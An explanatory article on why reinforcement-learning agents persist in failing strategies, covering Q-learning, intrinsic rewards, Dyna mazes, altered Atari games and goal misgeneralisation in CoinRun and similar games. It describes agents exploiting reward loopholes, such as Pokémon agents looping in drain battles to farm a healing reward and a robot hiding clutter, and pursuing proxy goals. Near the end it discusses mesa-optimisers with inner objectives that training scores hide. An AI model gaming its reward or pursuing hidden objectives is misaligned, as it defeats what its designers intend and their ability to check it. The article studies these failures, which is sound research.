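# Why reinforcement-learning agents fail to recognise failure, and how intrinsic rewards can trap them in loops

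## What a game-playing agent learns, and what counts as failure

Peter Whidden trained a program to play the video game Pokémon Red, rewarding it for every screen unlike the ones it had stored. The program left its first room and went outdoors, but then stayed in the starting town, where animated flowers and water produced such screens more easily than travelling to the next town did. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes Whidden's account among 26 cases of learning systems behaving unexpectedly.

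Whidden used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error. The system, which researchers call an agent, tries actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that brought higher numbers. Such agents have beaten top professionals at Go, poker and several video games. They can also keep repeating useless behaviour for as long as they run, mostly because of what those numbers include and leave out.

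### States, actions and rewards

An agent's environment is everything outside the agent. At each step the agent receives a description of the environment's current state and picks an action. It then receives a reward, which is a single number, and a description of the new state. The agent's policy is the rule that turns descriptions into actions. In a large game the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights.

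A later Pokémon agent is a good example because *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025), which Whidden co-authored, describes its whole set-up. In the game, the player walks around a large map, collects creatures and uses them to fight other trainers. The agent receives the current screen and the two previous ones as grey images, each shrunk to 72 by 80 pixels. It also receives a small map of the places it has visited, the health and level of each of its creatures, and flags for completed events. It chooses one of seven Game Boy buttons every 24 frames.

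An episode is one run from start to finish. A game of chess ends by itself, but Pokémon Red is so long that researchers have to limit each episode. Pleines and colleagues allowed 10,240 steps, plus 2,048 more for each event the agent completed. Whidden's earlier agent played forty sessions in parallel, each lasting two hours of game time, according to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*.

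The major objectives in the game lie hours of play apart, so Pleines and colleagues built a reward out of smaller things:

- 2 for each completed event, such as a won trainer battle or a step in the story
- 0.005 for each location the agent had not yet visited in that episode
- an amount in proportion to the health its creatures regained
- an amount that depended on its creatures' levels

Researchers call this practice, extra rewards for intermediate steps, reward shaping. The agent receives only the sum, with no label on the parts.

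Extrinsic reward, such as a game's score or a win, comes from the task. The learning system computes intrinsic reward itself and adds it to the task's reward or uses it instead. Whidden's novelty reward was intrinsic because the system computed it by comparing the current screen with its own store of past screens. The 0.005 reward for a new location is a borderline case because it depends on where the agent has already been, but the trainers read the location out of the game.

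Such rewards exist because an agent has to divide its time between exploitation (doing what has worked best so far) and exploration (trying other things in case they work better). Random button presses explore Pokémon Red very badly. When Pleines and colleagues removed the reward for new locations, the agent visited an average of 35 locations per episode, compared with about 4,300 when it had the reward, and reached none of the game's milestones. When they made the reward ten times larger, the agent did little besides explore. It beat Brock, the first of the game's gym leaders, in 4% of test episodes, compared with 99% for the standard agent.

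What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The Pokémon agent used 0.997. Pleines and colleagues give its effective horizon as 333 steps, which is 1/(1 − 0.997). A reward that far away counts for about 37% of its full value. The agent has no access to its future rewards, so it learns a value estimate, which is a prediction of the return from each state or each action.

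### How an estimate changes

The simplest method for learning value estimates is probably Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. It keeps a table with one number, $Q(s,a)$, for every pair of a state and an action: the estimated return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the best action from then on. After each step it corrects one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

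- $s$ and $a$ are the state the agent was in and the action it took.
- $r$ is the reward that followed, and $s'$ is the state in which the agent then found itself.
- $\max_b Q(s',b)$ is the highest estimate in the table for any action $b$ in that new state.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, as above.
- $\alpha$ (alpha), the learning rate, is a fraction that sets how far one experience moves the entry.

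The first two terms in the bracket form the target, a new estimate that uses the reward just received. The whole bracket is the prediction error, which is the target minus the old estimate. A positive error raises the entry and a negative error lowers it.

In a toy example, an agent stands at a door. Pushing the door has always led to a treasure worth 10 and ended the episode, so the estimate for "push" has settled at 10. Another route has an estimate of 5. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9 and $\alpha$ be 0.1. Then somebody locks the door. The agent pushes, receives 0, and remains at the door, where pushing still has the highest estimate. The target is therefore 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, the error is −1, and the estimate drops from 10 to 9.9.

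Each further push lowers the estimate by another 1%. An agent that always picks the highest estimate will push the locked door 69 times before the other route's estimate is higher. Learning is slow because the target still contains the outdated estimate. If a failed push ended the episode instead, the target would be 0 and seven pushes would be enough. With the Pokémon agent's discount factor of 0.997 instead of 0.9, it would take roughly 2,300 pushes rather than 69.

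Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that, despite such errors, the estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1 under four conditions. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, the table must hold a separate entry for each state-action pair, rewards must be bounded, and the learning rates must shrink at a suitable pace (their sum infinite, the sum of their squares finite).

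This is a strong result, but the proof assumes that the world's rules stay the same. An agent whose learning rate has shrunk as the theorem requires will be slow to react to a lock added late in training. "Correct" also means correct about the reward the agent receives, and the theorem doesn't cover whether that reward matches what anyone wanted.

Pokémon Red has far too many states for a table, so Pleines and colleagues used a neural network with one output for the policy and another for the value estimate. They trained it with proximal policy optimisation. Training still makes an action more probable if it turns out better than the value estimate, and less probable if it turns out worse. To discourage large changes, the method gives no extra gain for moving an action's probability more than about 20% in the direction the data favour during one round of training.

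### What failure is to an agent

Pixels, health points and rewards all reach the agent as numbers, and none of them means "this plan has failed". The nearest equivalent is a negative prediction error, which occurs when the return is lower than the agent's estimate, but an agent can fail without one. An agent that loses a battle it predicted it would lose has an error of zero. An agent can also collect exactly the return it predicted while doing nothing its builders wanted.

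The designer's objective is what the builders want the agent to achieve, and it may differ from the reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) distinguish the two and examine when a reward can express a goal. They model a goal as a ranking of possible histories (or of gambles over histories), and prove that some reward function and discount reproduce the ranking if and only if it obeys five axioms. Four are the standard conditions on rational preference, one of which rules out cyclic preferences. The fifth constrains how the ranking treats delay.

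So a faithful reward exists for a large class of objectives, but nobody may have written it down. Dharna and colleagues say that most experienced developers have learned to expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions. Their example is a household robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and might hide things in the wrong cupboards. Reducing visible clutter is a proxy reward, a substitute for the tidy house the owner wanted.

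The rewards in the theorem of Bowling and colleagues depend only on the latest observation and action. The hundredth repetition of a step therefore brings the same reward as the first, unless the observation includes some record of the earlier repetitions.

An agent "recognises" failure, as the word is used here, when its estimates or behaviour change after something goes wrong. This doesn't imply that it is aware of the failure. An agent can fail to recognise a failure because the reward doesn't reflect it, because the value estimate doesn't predict it, or because the failure is registered but the agent's estimates and behaviour don't change.

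#### The reward does not register it

Suppose the locked door rattles, and the reward function gives 1 for each rattle. The target for another push is now 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, which equals the old estimate, so the error is zero. Pushing the door forever is worth as much as the treasure, and more training won't change the estimate because it is already correct.

Pleines and colleagues saw something similar with their reward for regained health. Agents that started with the creature Bulbasaur learned to fight wild Zubats in a cave using a move that drains the opponent's health, while the Zubats used a similar move to drain it back. The battles became nearly endless, and the agents kept collecting the healing reward. These agents healed about 400 times per episode, against 13 for the standard agent. They beat Brock in 95% of test episodes but never reached the next city. Without the healing reward,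 agents reached it in 26% of episodes, so the reward was fairly clearly what kept them in the cave. Removing it wasn't a general cure, since most of the other agents did worse without it. An unproductive loop is a cycle of states that an agent keeps revisiting without getting closer to the designer's objective.

#### The value estimate does not predict it

Sometimes failure does affect the reward, but so much later that the agent's estimate of future reward hardly reflects it when the agent chooses an action. The credit assignment problem is working out which of many earlier actions deserves the credit or blame for a late reward.

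In one experiment, Pleines and colleagues let the agent choose its first creature. Squirtle is the best choice against Brock, but the agent consistently took Charmander, which was one button press closer. Beating Brock takes over 3,000 steps on average, and with a discount factor of 0.997, a reward of 2 that far off is worth about 0.00024 when the agent chooses. The agent also receives a reward of 2 for choosing a creature, and collecting it one step sooner is worth 0.006, about 25 times as much. The agent's estimate may not even be wrong as a prediction of discounted reward, because discounting nearly removes the later difficulty with Brock from that quantity.

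Other estimates are wrong. The agent may never have seen the situation in training, which can happen even to a program that has played millions of games against copies of itself (self-play). Or the observation may omit information that affects the outcome. The Pokémon agent's data on its own creatures include health and level but not species or moves, so a team that can beat Brock and a team that can't may get similar estimates.

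#### It registers, and nothing changes

The locked door with no rattle is the slow version of this, because every push yields a negative error but the behaviour stays the same for 69 pushes. Learning can also stop altogether. Developers usually train an agent for a limited period and then deploy it with fixed weights, so it no longer learns from what happens. If the estimate for pushing is 10 when training ends, it will still be 10 after seventy thousand failed pushes. Outside training there is often no reward signal either, so nobody computes the prediction error that would have exposed the problem.

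An agent with fixed weights can still change its behaviour within an episode if its network carries a memory from step to step. Pleines and colleagues trained one agent with such a memory and compared it with others on a small quest that requires three interactions in the right order inside a house, where leaving early resets the sequence. Of their fastest agents without memory, 71% visited the house and 19% finished the quest. Of the agents with memory, 49% reached the nearby city and 48% finished, so nearly every one that got that far succeeded. Pleines and colleagues take this as a sign that memory helps, which seems plausible, but each figure comes from five training runs and the standard deviations are around 40 percentage points.

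## Why an agent carries on after its strategy stops working

At the locked door, the agent's estimate was 10 for pushing (the old action) and 5 for the alternative. Suppose again that every failed push ends the episode.

Each failure then removes a fraction α of the old action's estimate, which after $n$ failures stands at

$$Q_n = 10\,(1-\alpha)^n$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent's estimate of the strategy's value falls to 5.31 after six failures and 4.78 after seven, at which point the agent switches. With a learning rate of 0.01, it switches after 69 failures, and with frozen weights it never switches.

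The delay also depends on how good the alternative is. If its reward is 1 instead of 5, an agent with a learning rate of 0.1 needs 22 failures before it switches.

A higher learning rate would help the agent respond faster to a change, but it would also make it more likely to abandon a good action after bad luck. Suppose the old action had always given a reward of 20 or 0 with equal probability, which also averages 10. An agent with a learning rate of 0.5 would abandon it after two zeros in a row, which have a probability of 1 in 4. At a rate of 0.1, it would take seven zeros in a row, which have a probability of 1 in 128. Some persistence is sensible because a single failure is weak evidence that the world has changed. The learning rate fixes in advance how much evidence the agent needs.

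### Bad news travels one step per visit

In that example, the failure comes right after the choice. More often, it comes much later. Suppose the agent must choose between two branches at a fork. One is a one-way corridor that takes five actions to walk and used to end in a treasure worth 10. The other is still worth 5. Without discounting (γ = 1), the agent's value estimate for each of the five actions in the corridor is 10.

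On the first trip after the treasure is removed, the agent receives 0 instead of the treasure's reward at the fifth action, and only that action's estimate changes. The fourth action's estimate changes on the second trip, when its target includes the lowered estimate for the fifth. The estimate at the fork, the only one that affects the choice, is still exactly 10 after four failed trips. Even with a learning rate of 1, which replaces each old estimate completely, the agent needs five trips to change its choice. With a rate of 0.1 it needs 47, compared with seven when the failure came immediately after the choice.

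Rewards are just as slow to change an agent's estimates for earlier steps. Sutton's 1990 paper *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes a maze on a 6 by 9 grid with a reward only at the goal. A system that learned only from real steps extended its known route by one step per trip, working back from the goal. Many later methods combine several future steps in each learning target, so outcomes affect earlier estimates sooner. Proximal policy optimisation usually does this.

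### An alternative the agent has never tried

If the agent has instead never tried the alternative action, its estimate for that action is whatever number the programmer started with, commonly 0. The old action's estimate shrinks by a tenth with each failure but never reaches 0. After 100 failures it is about 0.0003, still above the alternative's 0. An agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate will therefore never try the other action and learn that its reward is 5.

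The usual remedy is to make the agent pick a random action on some steps, say 10%. With two actions available, it tries the neglected one about once in 20 steps. A single try raises that action's estimated value from 0 to 0.5, and the old action's estimate falls below 0.5 at the 29th failure. This works well when one unusual action is enough. If escaping requires three particular actions in a row, with four actions available at each step, the chance of taking all three at random is 1 in 64,000.

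Programmers can also set all the agent's initial reward estimates too high, so that every untried action looks better than the tried ones. This makes the agent try everything early on. But the estimates fall as it does so, and the effect will probably be gone by the time a change in the environment, such as a locked door, makes the agent's strategy fail.

### The hundredth attempt looks like the first

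An agent could also change its behaviour without learning if the failed attempt changed what it observes. But a deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same observation, so if the action leaves the observation unchanged, the agent will repeat it, no matter how many times it has already failed.

The web demonstration *What are infinite loops in RL?* illustrates this with a hand-written policy on a 3 by 3 grid. In the square directly above the goal, the policy deliberately moves the agent left into a wall instead of down to the goal. The agent stays where it is and repeats the same move.

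Longer loops work the same way. If the environment is also deterministic, then once the agent returns to a state, everything that followed the first visit will happen again. In an environment with $N$ states, such an agent either finishes within $N$ steps or cycles forever. The cycle could pass through forty rooms, and a person watching might take a while to notice it.

The argument holds only if the state itself repeats, not just the agent's observation of it. A stuck door that gives way at the fiftieth push changes a little with each push, even if it looks the same, so repeating the action eventually works.

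Randomness breaks exact loops. If the policy gives the right action a probability of 1% at the square above the goal, the agent escapes after 100 attempts on average, although it has a 37% chance of still being there after 100. Training tends to push these probabilities towards 0 or 1, because each success makes the favoured action more likely, so a well-trained policy may have little randomness left. Researchers who test agents on Atari games often add randomness to the game itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which the game ignored the agent's new choice a quarter of the time and repeated its previous action. That prevents two games from being identical, but the policy still responds to each observation as before.

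Memory addresses the problem more directly. If the observation includes a count of failed pushes, or the network carries information from step to step, the agent's input on the hundredth attempt differs from its input on the first, so its response can differ too. The standard Atari agent has very little memory. It receives the last four images, taken four frames apart, which cover about a quarter of a second of play. That is enough to show which way a ball is moving, but usually not to include the last lost point.

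An agent with a memory may not use it to give up on a failing strategy. If it trained only on doors that open, it has never gained anything by trying something else after a failed push, so training has given it no reason to switch. In the small Pokémon quest where memory seemed to help, the agent trained on the quest itself and could learn that the order of the quest's steps mattered.

### Mazes that change

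Sutton's main interest was planning. His Dyna systems keep a model of the world that records where each action led and what reward it brought. Between real steps, they run the learning rule on imagined steps drawn from the model. With 100 imagined steps per real step, a Dyna system usually found the best route through the 6 by 9 maze by its fourth trip.

Imagined steps should also help an agent adjust when a reward disappears. In the corridor with the missing treasure, the agent needs only one failed trip to record that the fifth action no longer gives a reward. Imagined steps can then carry the lower estimate back to the fork before the agent returns there.

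Sutton ran two experiments to test how such systems cope when the world changes. He compared three versions, each with ten imagined steps per real one:

- Dyna-AHC stores its policy separately from its value estimates.
- Dyna-Q− uses Q-learning, so the estimates themselves determine the action.
- Dyna-Q+ is the same with a bonus for actions it hasn't tried recently.

In the blocking experiment, a short path led to the goal for the first 1,000 steps. Then Sutton blocked it and opened a longer one. Over 50 runs, Dyna-AHC collected almost no further reward in the remaining 2,000 steps. Both Q-learning versions reliably found the new path, but took about 800 steps to do so. Sutton doesn't explain why Dyna-AHC did so badly. Plausibly, the first 1,000 steps had built up strong action preferences in its separate policy, which then took a long time to reverse.

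The 800 steps show a limit of planning. Even after the model records the block, it has no correct information about the newly opened path until the agent explores it. Before then, more planning only reuses old data.

The shortcut experiment shows this more clearly. Only a long path existed at first, and after 3,000 steps Sutton opened a shorter one and left the long one open. Dyna-AHC and Dyna-Q− never found the shorter path. The long path still gave exactly the reward they predicted, so the prediction error stayed at zero.

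Dyna-Q+ did find it. It counts how many steps have passed since the agent last tried each action in each state, and adds a bonus to the learning rule that grows with the square root of the count:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \kappa\sqrt{n(s,a)} + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $n(s,a)$ is the count and κ (kappa) is a small constant that sets the size of the bonus. An action the agent has just taken gets no bonus, and the bonus for a neglected action grows with every step. In the earlier example, the untried action started with an estimate of 0. If κ is 0.1 and planning keeps that estimate equal to the action's bonus, then after 28 failures it has risen to 0.53, while the old action's estimate has fallen to 0.52. The agent is then certain to try the alternative, whereas random exploration would have left this to chance.

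The bonus is an intrinsic reward, and in this case it stops the agent from persisting with its old strategy. It can work even when the neglected action is on the far side of the maze, because the bonus is added to the estimates and imagined steps carry it back to the agent's current position. A textbook exercise proposes using the bonus only when choosing an action and leaving it out of the estimates. Weatherwax (2005) tried this on the shortcut maze, and the agent didn't find the new path. This is one person's informal experiment, but the result makes sense, because a bonus left out of the estimates can only affect choices in the state the agent is already in.

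Testing old actions takes time. Dyna-Q+ learned the long route fastest, but then earned slightly less reward than it could have over the first 3,000 steps because it kept re-testing actions. Sutton expects it to end up doing worse than the version without the bonus in a world that never changes. He suggests letting the system learn the size of the bonus from how changeable its world is. His mazes were also small enough to keep a count for every action in every state, but video games are too large for that.

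### Video games with one thing altered

Researchers have tested larger agents mostly by training them on a game, changing the game, and measuring the score. In the game Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at rows of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky and colleagues (2017) trained A3C, a deep reinforcement learning method, on the ordinary game and then moved the paddle up a few pixels. A3C averaged 0.6 points on the changed game, while the researchers' own system, which learns rules about how objects affect each other and plans with them, averaged 41.

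A3C also did poorly with a wall in the middle of the screen, scoring about 10 points against the other system's 35. A3C had to find the objects in the raw image, whereas the other system received a list of them. When Kansky and colleagues gave A3C the object information as well, it still scored only 11 points with the shifted paddle.

The result is suggestive, but the evidence is weak. The A3C figures average the best two of five training runs, and the standard deviations are larger than the means (0.6 ± 20 with the shifted paddle). There is no A3C score for the unaltered game, so the size of the drop is unknown. A3C also trained on 200,000 frames, a thousandth of the 200 million now usual for Atari agents.

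Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) tested this more systematically in *HackAtari*. Atari's game code isn't public, so they altered games by overwriting the console's memory while the game ran. In Pong, for example, they could freeze the opponent's paddle after it returned the ball. They trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) on 10 million frames of the original game and tested them on the altered one. For comparison, they trained other agents on the altered game, and had at least three people per game practise on the original and then play both versions. Eight of their nine comparisons follow.

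| Game and change | PPO, original game | Same agents, altered game | PPO trained on altered game | People, original | People, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 91 | 2 | 82 | 1 | −13 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |
| Freeway, cars all one colour | 31 | 25 | 33 | 22 | 29 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks stand still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
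| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Pong, opponent freezes | 16 | −13 | 18 | −14 | −12 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |

PPO's scores fell in every altered game, while people's scores rose in all of them except Boxing. The human averages are rough because there were few players and their scores varied widely, but the increases in Kangaroo and Donkey Kong are too big to be noise.

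The fourth column shows that, in most cases, agents trained on the altered game did about as well as the original agents had on the original game, or better. So the altered games were learnable with the same network and input, but what the original agents had learned didn't carry over to them.

In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, even the retrained agents scored 0. According to Delfosse and colleagues, the PPO agents never received the reward for reaching the end of the level in either game. In Kangaroo, the player has to climb to a baby kangaroo at the top of the screen, and can also score by punching monkeys. Removing the monkeys made the climb safe, but it also removed a source of points the agents had relied on, and the remaining reward was too far away to find by chance.

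Blüml and colleagues expanded this test in 2025. They trained six algorithms, most of them on 17 games, for 200 million frames, then tested them on about 30 alterations with no further learning. They chose alterations that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. To check this, they had 128 people each practise one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then play the original for 15 minutes and the altered version for another 15. People did better on the altered version in 13 of the games, slightly worse on Bank Heist with police cars in constant pursuit, and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze.

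The agents' scores mostly fell sharply. In Kangaroo without enemies, PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0, while people's scores rose from 460 to 2,431. In Frostbite, where the player jumps between drifting ice blocks, the algorithm DQN fell from 5,431 to 198 when the blocks stood still in line, while people rose from 1,373 to 7,540. IMPALA did best, but it still lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games.

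These relative drops can mislead. In Pong with the freezing opponent, PPO fell from 18 to −15, but the people in the study scored −15 on the ordinary game and −12 on the altered one. In the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, people averaged 674 points, and the five algorithms tested there scored between 328 and 1,412. The agents lost a superhuman skill and often ended up near a beginner's level, though in Kangaroo and Frostbite they fell far below it.

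Not every change lowered scores. In Asterix, replacing the hero with his friend Obelix raised IMPALA's average from about 3,500 to 240,000, partly because objects are worth more in that version (random play also scores nine times as much).

### Persistence, or just an unfamiliar picture?

Blüml and colleagues argue that a drop in performance on an easier game exposes flawed reasoning, since extra difficulty can't explain it. This is a good argument against difficulty as the cause, but the drop could also come from unfamiliarity. Ice that stays still is easier for a person, who understands what that means, but an agent trained only on moving ice has never seen it, so its network could output nearly anything.

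Some failures clearly come from misreading the screen rather than from a strategy that no longer works. Painting the paddle and ball red in Breakout cut a PPO agent's score from 391 points to 4. A second PPO agent, trained on images that showed only where the objects were, without colours, scored 259 before the change and 256 after it. The second agent's strategy still worked, so the first agent's trouble was in reading the screen. Moving the shields in Space Invaders three pixels to the right cut a DQN agent's score from 4,173 to 475, although the move hardly affects play and the old strategy should still have worked.

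Hiding the colours didn't help everywhere, however. In Frostbite, the same kind of agent's score dropped from 290 to 4 when the ice blocks stayed still. Seeing the objects correctly is apparently not enough if the agent has learned to time its jumps for moving blocks.

Pong is the best example of agents persisting with a failed strategy. The computer opponent always moves towards the height of the ball, so its paddle is a good guide to the ball's height. Agents learn to follow the paddle, and when it freezes they keep following it and lose point after point, even though the ball is still visible and the screen contains no new colours or objects. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills but pursues something other than what its designers intended. Whether following the paddle is a goal or just a bad way of locating the ball is debatable.

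The score of 0 in Kangaroo is harder to interpret because an agent could get it by punching the air where monkeys used to be, by walking into a wall, or by wandering about. Only the first two would count as unproductive loops. Random play also scores 0.

The test's design also guaranteed that the agents would persist. They had frozen weights and a quarter of a second of memory, so they couldn't adapt even after losing thirty games. Unlike the agents, the human players had 15 minutes to learn the altered game. They may also have known what had changed, since the sample instructions that Blüml and colleagues reproduce, for the chicken-crossing game Freeway, include the fact that all the cars have stopped. The comparison fairly reflects how developers deploy such agents, but it can't show how quickly an agent would drop a failing strategy if its training continued.

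The results in the fourth column of the table don't settle that either, because those agents trained on the altered game instead of the original and so had no old habit to lose. To measure unlearning, an experimenter would train an agent on the ordinary game, switch it to the altered one with learning still on, and count the points it lost before its behaviour changed. Sutton's 800 steps are a measurement of this kind, for an agent using a table of estimates in a small maze.

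## When training teaches a stand-in for the goal

The Pong agents that kept following a frozen paddle had learned from a reward that was correct because it counted points, which is what the designers wanted. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent trained with a correct reward learns a stand-in for the goal because the two match during training, as the movements of the paddle and the ball did.

In the video game CoinRun, for example, the player's character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin at the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) sets out the original rules, in which the only reward comes from collecting the coin. A level ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on as many as they like.

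Suppose one policy looks for the coin and goes to it, while another runs right and dodges whatever is in the way. In every training level the coin lies at the right end, so both policies collect it and earn the same return. The learning rule uses only what happens in those levels, which provides no basis for favouring either policy. Training on ten times as many levels of the same kind would not break the tie. An observer can tell which policy the agent learned only when somebody moves the coin to the middle of a level, because one policy then collects it and the other runs past.

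The same ambiguity exists outside games. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a system trained to judge whether code is correct, using labels that are always right. It might learn to predict the correct label, or to predict the label a human engineer would give. Both are optimal in training, but they differ on code designed to mislead the engineer.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give two conditions for the effect:

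- Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills. Otherwise it tends to memorise a sequence of moves and is simply incompetent in a new level.
- Some proxy must go along with the intended reward in training and come apart from it later. Otherwise an agent that scores well in training couldn't be pursuing anything else.

Both conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because they also hold for an agent that did learn to go to the coin. Which goal an agent learns depends on the inductive bias of the network and the training method, meaning their tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others when the data allow several. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up proxies that depend on simpler features than the real goal, or that occur more often than the reward. They also point out that nearly every realistic task meets the two necessary conditions.

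### Running past the coin

Langosco and colleagues used PPO to train agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 CoinRun levels, in which the coin always lay next to the wall at the right end. They then moved the coin to random reachable places and tested the agents without further training. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

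The share of coins collected is a misleading measure here, because an agent that runs right will bump into many of them. A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), used the same amount of training, 200 million steps, and found that the agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, which shows how often the coin is collected just by passing it, did so in 55.50%. Training on the coin therefore raised the collection rate by less than four percentage points once the coin had moved.

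In one of the replication's examples, the agent reached the right wall and got stuck in an unproductive loop, jumping against the wall with the coin in plain view behind the agent. In training, reaching the wall meant reaching the coin, which ended the level, so the agent had no experience of continuing from there. The agents of Langosco and colleagues also had no memory. Their networks received one image at a time, so once a missed coin had scrolled out of view, nothing in the input showed that it had been there.

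### Does the agent register the missed coin?

Langosco and colleagues checked the network's value estimate as well as its policy, to see whether the estimate might still be accurate when the policy was wrong.

A comparison of the value estimate on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin, found that the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, whether or not there was a coin. So the agent's estimate doesn't drop when it runs past a coin, and nothing inside the agent corresponds to having missed it.

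Waiting at the wall also produces almost no prediction error. As with the locked door, a failed jump leaves the agent where the estimate is still high, so with these experiments' discount factor of 0.999, the error is only 0.1% of the estimate. A large error would come only when time ran out, and the agent couldn't have learned from it because these tests ran without learning.

Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right, even though the value estimate was highest just to the left of the wall. A policy consistent with that estimate would have stopped there or come back. Training had tied the value estimate to the wall and the policy to the direction, so two outputs of one network depended on different stand-ins for the coin.

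Even if the value estimate fell correctly after the agent missed a coin, the drop wouldn't alert the agent to turn back, because PPO uses the estimate to adjust the policy during training, not to choose actions.

### Corners, keys and colours

In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained a series of agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner, using a larger region for each agent. Because the cheese was no longer always in the corner, agents could get slightly more reward by looking for it. Agents did improve as the region grew, but they kept using the location as a cue until the region was quite large.

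The keys-and-chests game doesn't depend on a fixed location. The agent picks up keys in a maze, each key opens one chest, and only opening a chest brings a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so grabbing every key was a good plan. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of them were useless and the detour reduced its discounted return. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen. (This resembles reward-value conflation, treating a means to reward as rewarding in itself.)

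The keys are probably the best example of a proxy that is easier to learn because it is more frequent. The agent often finds keys, and they nearly always lead to a reward, whereas a chest gives a reward only if the agent already holds a key.

In the last of these games, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time over 102 trials, excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way. Whether this is a mistake depends on which feature the designers intended as the goal, because training did not distinguish colour from shape.

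Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape mostly mattered more to their agents than colour, the opposite of what the previous result suggests. They trained 108 agents, also with PPO and a network designed for images, to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue ring in small mazes. Some agents had one goal object, while others trained on one and then another. Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 possible pairs, and recorded which it reached first. Crosses mattered most and black least. The two results don't have to conflict, because the objects differed, but they make it hard to predict from general principles which stand-in an agent will learn.

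Each agent's choices were largely consistent, though. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and used the difference between two scores to set the probability that the agent would choose one object over the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training didn't require this consistency, because the agents had only ever had one rewarded object to choose.

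Earlier goals also left traces. Features of the first goal object kept their pull after training on the second, and a feature that both objects shared made the agent learn less about the new one. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each feature has a value and an object's value is their sum. In its simplest form, training raises the features of the current goal object equally until the object reaches some target value $T$. If the object's value at the start is $V$ and it has two features, each one gains

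$$\frac{T - V}{2}$$

Let $T$ be 10 and start every feature at 0. Training on a red diamond brings "red" and "diamond" to 5 each. If the goal then becomes a red cross, the cross already has a value of 5 because it is red. The shortfall of 5 is split equally, so "red" rises to 7.5 and "cross" only to 2.5, half of what it would have reached in training on the red cross alone. The red diamond is now worth 12.5 and the red cross 10. The agent reaches the red cross when it is the only object in the maze, but if both were present, it would go to the red diamond, which its latest training never rewarded.

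The full model gives some features more weight than others and has 57 parameters fitted to 298 agents, including some that trained with a distracting object present. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it still predicted the choices of agents trained in two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the order apparently matters less than the example suggests. All the agents had the same type of network and trained on the same type of task, with a single training run each.

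### Is there a goal inside?

"The agent wants to reach the end of the level" is a convenient description, but researchers disagree about how literally to take it.

Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, take the idea of a stand-in goal most literally. Training could produce a model that is itself an optimiser, choosing between options according to its own objective. They call this mesa-optimisation. The inner objective may differ from the one the designers specified, and a good score in training wouldn't reveal the difference. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from their own results, because goal misgeneralisation can happen without an inner optimiser and their experiments don't show one.

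Alex Turner argues in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot gets a reward for putting trash in a bin, training strengthens its routines for spotting and carrying trash, because those were active before the reward. The robot mostly wasn't thinking about reward at that point, so training has little such thinking to strengthen. Turner limits the argument to methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly without a model of the world.

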